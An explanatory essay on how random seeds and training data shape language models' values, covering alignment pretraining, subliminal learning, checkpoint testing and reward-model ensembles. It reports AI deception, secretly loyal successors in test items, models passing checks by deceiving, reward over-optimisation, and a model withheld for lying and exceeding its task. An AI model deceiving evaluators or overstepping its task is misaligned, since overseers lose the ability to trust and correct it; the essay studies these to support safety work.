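Thirty million GPU-hours would occupy 10,000 GPUs for about four months, and the resulting estimate would be for a model far smaller than those behind current chatbots. A single training run of the largest models is already a major expense, so nobody can repeat it 1,500 times to see how often it goes wrong.

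Twenty clean runs are also weak evidence of safety. If 14% of runs produced a bad model, twenty runs would still all come out clean about 5% of the time, so the developer can rule out only rates above that. These figures assume that the examination detects every bad model. If it detects half of them, the number of runs needed for the 1 in 500 case doubles to about 3,000.

Small models need so little compute that researchers can train many of them and use them to answer some of the same questions, such as whether a change in the data shifts the average more than a change of seed does, and whether a behaviour varies between runs at all. If bad runs are the far end of a bell curve, fifty small runs give a usable estimate of the curve's width, which researchers can use to calculate how often runs cross the limit. This calculation fails when the bad runs come from a separate mechanism.

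Small runs can't establish the rate for a large model. Predictions became more alike across seeds in the larger Pythia models, but the gap between refusal profiles showed no clear trend with size, so there is no general rule for extrapolating. Some failures also require abilities that small models lack, so running more seeds won't reveal them. For example, a model can't deceive its trainers about its goals if it can't work out that it is being trained.

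Repeating only the post-training of a large model takes less compute than repeating all of its training, but it doesn't capture randomness in pretraining, which in Chang and colleagues' experiment affected refusal rates more than randomness in post-training.

### Changing what the model reads

The most direct way to move $m(d)$ is to change the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the source of the cost figure above, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI systems affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. They pretrained models on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. One model got ordinary data. Another got data with most text about AI filtered out. Two more got ordinary data plus artificial documents, making up about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. In one set the systems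 choose badly, and in the other they choose well, often after considering the bad option.

The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, a model designing its successor can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the current model's goals. Articles and podcasts were the source of 2,671 questions, and the artificial documents covered situations like those. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and no documents had been written for them. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

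| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary data may have had little preference either way, while the model trained on the good examples had a clear one. That preference carried over to the textbook questions and lasted through identical post-training on more than two million conversations. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

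Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition because more seeds were too expensive. Their error bars cover variation across prompt wordings but not across training runs. The choice of seed could therefore have produced some of the difference between conditions, and the six-point rise from the bad examples is small enough that the seed might account for all of it.

Luck is a poor explanation for the large effect, though. Tice and colleagues also took the finished ordinary model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from the good examples. This version shares its initialisation and pretraining run with the ordinary model, so neither can explain why it behaves better. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, almost as rarely as the model that had seen the good examples throughout (13.2%). A developer can therefore change the result near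 the end of a pretraining run, even without being able to predict how the run will turn out.

The test is better evidence about values than a simple opinion survey because every question appeared with its answers in both orders. But it is still a multiple-choice test of a model too small to carry out long tasks on its own, so it measures which action the model picks rather than how it acts. The good examples lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 points and did not protect the models from emergent misalignment.

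### Whether data works the same way with every seed

If the same text pushed one run towards honesty and another towards deceit, changing the data would be a gamble. A 2026 study of the Pythia models gives some indirect evidence against this. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, score a batch of text by how far it moves the weights towards the point where that run eventually ends:

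$$C_t = \lVert\theta_N - \theta_t\rVert^2 - \lVert\theta_N - \theta_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

The score is positive if the step at time $t$ moves the weights closer to their final values $\theta_N$, and negative if it moves them further away. The estimates for individual texts use 154 saved checkpoints from each of 18 runs, twelve of which came from PolyPythias.

Literature scored relatively high early in training, and text on science and computing scored higher later. The pattern was much the same across seeds, except in one of the two outlier runs that van der Wal and colleagues had identified.

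Nishida and colleagues' further finding, that changing only the initialisation made even less difference than changing only the data order, is no longer valid. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, examined the three released models that were supposed to differ only in their initialisation. They found that something had reset the models' weights to those of the original model by the first saved step, so all three had in effect started from the same weights. The main finding still holds, because Tang and colleagues confirmed that the PolyPythias runs in which both factors vary do start from different weights.

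However, the score is about weights, not behaviour. Each run has its own end point, so two runs could draw on the same kinds of text in the same order and still end with different values.

### When the starting point changes the effect

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is a case where the same data does have different effects on different models. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on what was left. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often, although it had never seen the word during this training. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different models.

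A simplified calculation shows why a shared start helps. Say both begin at $\theta_0$, and the teacher has moved a short distance $\Delta$ from there by acquiring its preference. Let $J$ list how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. One step of gradient descent towards the teacher's outputs then moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

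$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

So whatever the inputs are about, the student never moves against the teacher's change and usually moves partly in the same direction. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is different and this overlap isn't guaranteed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the related argument that two networks must start out very similar to develop the same arbitrary links between a preference and a pattern of numbers.

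Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar shift. When they added the student's shift to a copy of the model that had not been fine-tuned, that copy acquired the preference too. Different models represent the same idea by different directions, which would explain why numbers from one model have little effect on another.

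A shared start is not strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues tested the factors separately, using Pythia models with 160 million weights. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on 10,000 of each teacher's number sequences, and measured how likely the students were to complete sentences like "My favorite animal is the" with that animal. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every comparison student trained on an unbiased model's numbers, and the typical increase among those students.

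| What teacher and student share | Students above every comparison | Typical increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initialisation, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not initialisation | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

In this family, the initialisation largely determines whether the numbers have any effect, but that isn't true of every family. Among OLMo models with a billion weights, 37% of students passed the same mark both when they shared only an initialisation with the teacher and when they shared neither the initialisation nor the pretraining text. When students learned from the teacher's full list of next-token probabilities instead of from its numbers, preferences passed between different models about as readily as between copies of the same model.

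Knowing the seed would not have been enough either. Tang and colleagues retrained one Pythia model with its original seed and software on different hardware. Preferences transferred between the original and the rerun only about as well as between models that share an initialisation but see their data in a different order. Chang and colleagues' reruns had also failed to reproduce a model's refusals.

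The effect is also fragile in other ways. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, got it only with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest alone, and only when the test prompt resembled the training prompt. One group of students named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt they had trained with, and 13% of the time without it. Which numbers the teacher happened to generate mattered much more than the student's training seed. (Tang and colleagues did get some transfer while training all the weights, so the title overstates the case.)

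Even if a dataset written by one model proves harmless in a trial on a second, it may still pass on a preference to a third that started from the same weights as the first. Reading the data will not reveal this. Such shared starting weights are common because companies often train new versions of a model on text from older ones. Developers can test for this effect by running the trial on the model they intend to train.

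### Testing partway through

A developer who can't forecast a run can still watch it and step in. Starting several runs and finishing only the most promising one costs less than it may seem. Ten runs stopped after a tenth of their training, with one of them continued to the end, cost

$$10 \times 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.9$$

times as much as a single run. But the method helps only if the early test says something about the finished model.

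Early signs sometimes predict how a run will turn out. The two failed PolyPythias runs departed from the normal course of training long before their scores dropped. But an early test can also mislead. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on text about misaligned AI chose the misaligned action more often than the ordinary model before post-training, but less often after both had identical post-training. Anyone choosing between the two before post-training would have discarded the one that ended up better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

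A weakness can also appear late. Tang and colleagues repeated their number experiment on 15 checkpoints between steps 25,000 and 143,000 of pretraining. At the early checkpoints, students picked up very little of the preference, even though their teachers had learned it almost perfectly. The effect then rose sharply, at a different time in each model. A developer who tested for subliminal learning at step 50,000 and found hardly any would have underestimated it in the finished model. With the other training method, which uses the teacher's full probabilities, the effect appeared by step 4,000 and didn't jump later, so when to test depends on what one is testing for.

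Large developers do interrupt training. OpenAI paused some of the training for its Astra models for two weeks after an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer while it set stricter safety and security requirements. It restarted a large run on August 28, 2026. This shows that a run of this size can stop and resume, although the pause was prompted by the incident rather than a bad score at a checkpoint.

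### Choosing among runs and combining them

A developer who can finish several runs with different seeds can keep the best one. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 20 is 1.87 above it, and the best of 100 is only 2.51 above it. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few runs.

How much of it is real depends on the test. If the true quality of the runs has standard deviation $\sigma$ and their test scores have the larger standard deviation $s$, because the test adds noise, picking the top score out of five gains about

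$$1.16 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{s}$$

in true quality. Jordan's figures for fine-tuning the larger BERT model ($\sigma = 2.08$ and $s = 2.24$ points) give a gain of 2.2 points. For the fully trained image networks, with 0.03 and 0.15, the gain is less than a hundredth of a point. Selecting for values would need a test that measures them as reliably as accuracy tests measured the BERT models. Otherwise the developer mostly picks the run that was lucky on the test.

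Combining runs can work better than choosing one. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tried this with reward models, networks that learn from human judgements to score a chatbot's answers. Post-training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well, so errors in the reward model can affect the chatbot's behaviour. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models, changing only the seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

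The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed much more once a chatbot was optimised for their scores. When two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 candidate answers, they chose different ones more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

Averaging several reward models cancels some of their errors. Suppose each model's error has a part $b$ that all of them share, a part that depends on the pretraining seed, with variance $\sigma_p^2$, and a part that depends on the fine-tuning seed, with variance $\sigma_f^2$. The random part of the error in an average of five then has variance

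$$\frac{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_f^2}{5} \quad \text{or} \quad \sigma_p^2 + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{5}$$

The first applies if all five models have different pretraining seeds, and the second if they share one pretraining run and differ only in fine-tuning. If both variances are 1, a single model has a variance of 2. Using five models that share a pretraining run reduces it to 1.2, and using five with different pretraining seeds reduces it to 0.4.

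The experiments came out in the same order. In a summarising task, Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models of the largest size they tested to choose the best of many candidate summaries. A still larger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with ordinary ones. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90%. The larger model was trained on the same human judgements as the models it assessed, but a separate language model without that training also favoured the summaries chosen by averaging.

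Averaging more reward models does not remove $b$. In a dialogue task, all the reward models gave higher scores to answers written as lists. About 8% of the answers in the human data were lists, but after reinforcement learning with the average of five reward models, the share was roughly 50%. In the summarising task, summaries doubled in length. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as more reward models are averaged, training converges on whatever their shared bias rewards.

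This reverses part of the argument from randomness. By comparing runs, a developer can detect errors that differ from seed to seed, and averaging the runs reduces them. An error that the data causes in every run is predictable but much harder to notice, because comparing runs doesn't reveal it.

### Testing the finished model

Nobody has to predict a run to examine what came out of it. If a share $p$ of runs are bad, and a test passes every good model but misses a share $q$ of the bad ones, the chance that a model which passes is nevertheless bad is

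$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)}$$

With $p = 1/500$ and a test that misses one bad model in ten, this chance is about 1 in 5,000. The test reduces the risk tenfold with a single training run, whereas measuring $p$ would have taken about 1,500 runs. But the test doesn't help if the bad models are deceptive enough to pass every time, because then $q = 1$ and the chance stays at 1 in 500.

OpenAI describes such a check in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. A new model must pass an alignment evaluation before the company's own staff may use it. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t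 Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had been expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

OpenAI could withhold the model without knowing why it behaved this way. These reports don't tie the result to a random seed. The data, the reward signals or the model's greater independence could equally have caused it. Distinguishing these causes from an unlucky seed would take at least one more run with the same recipe and a different seed.
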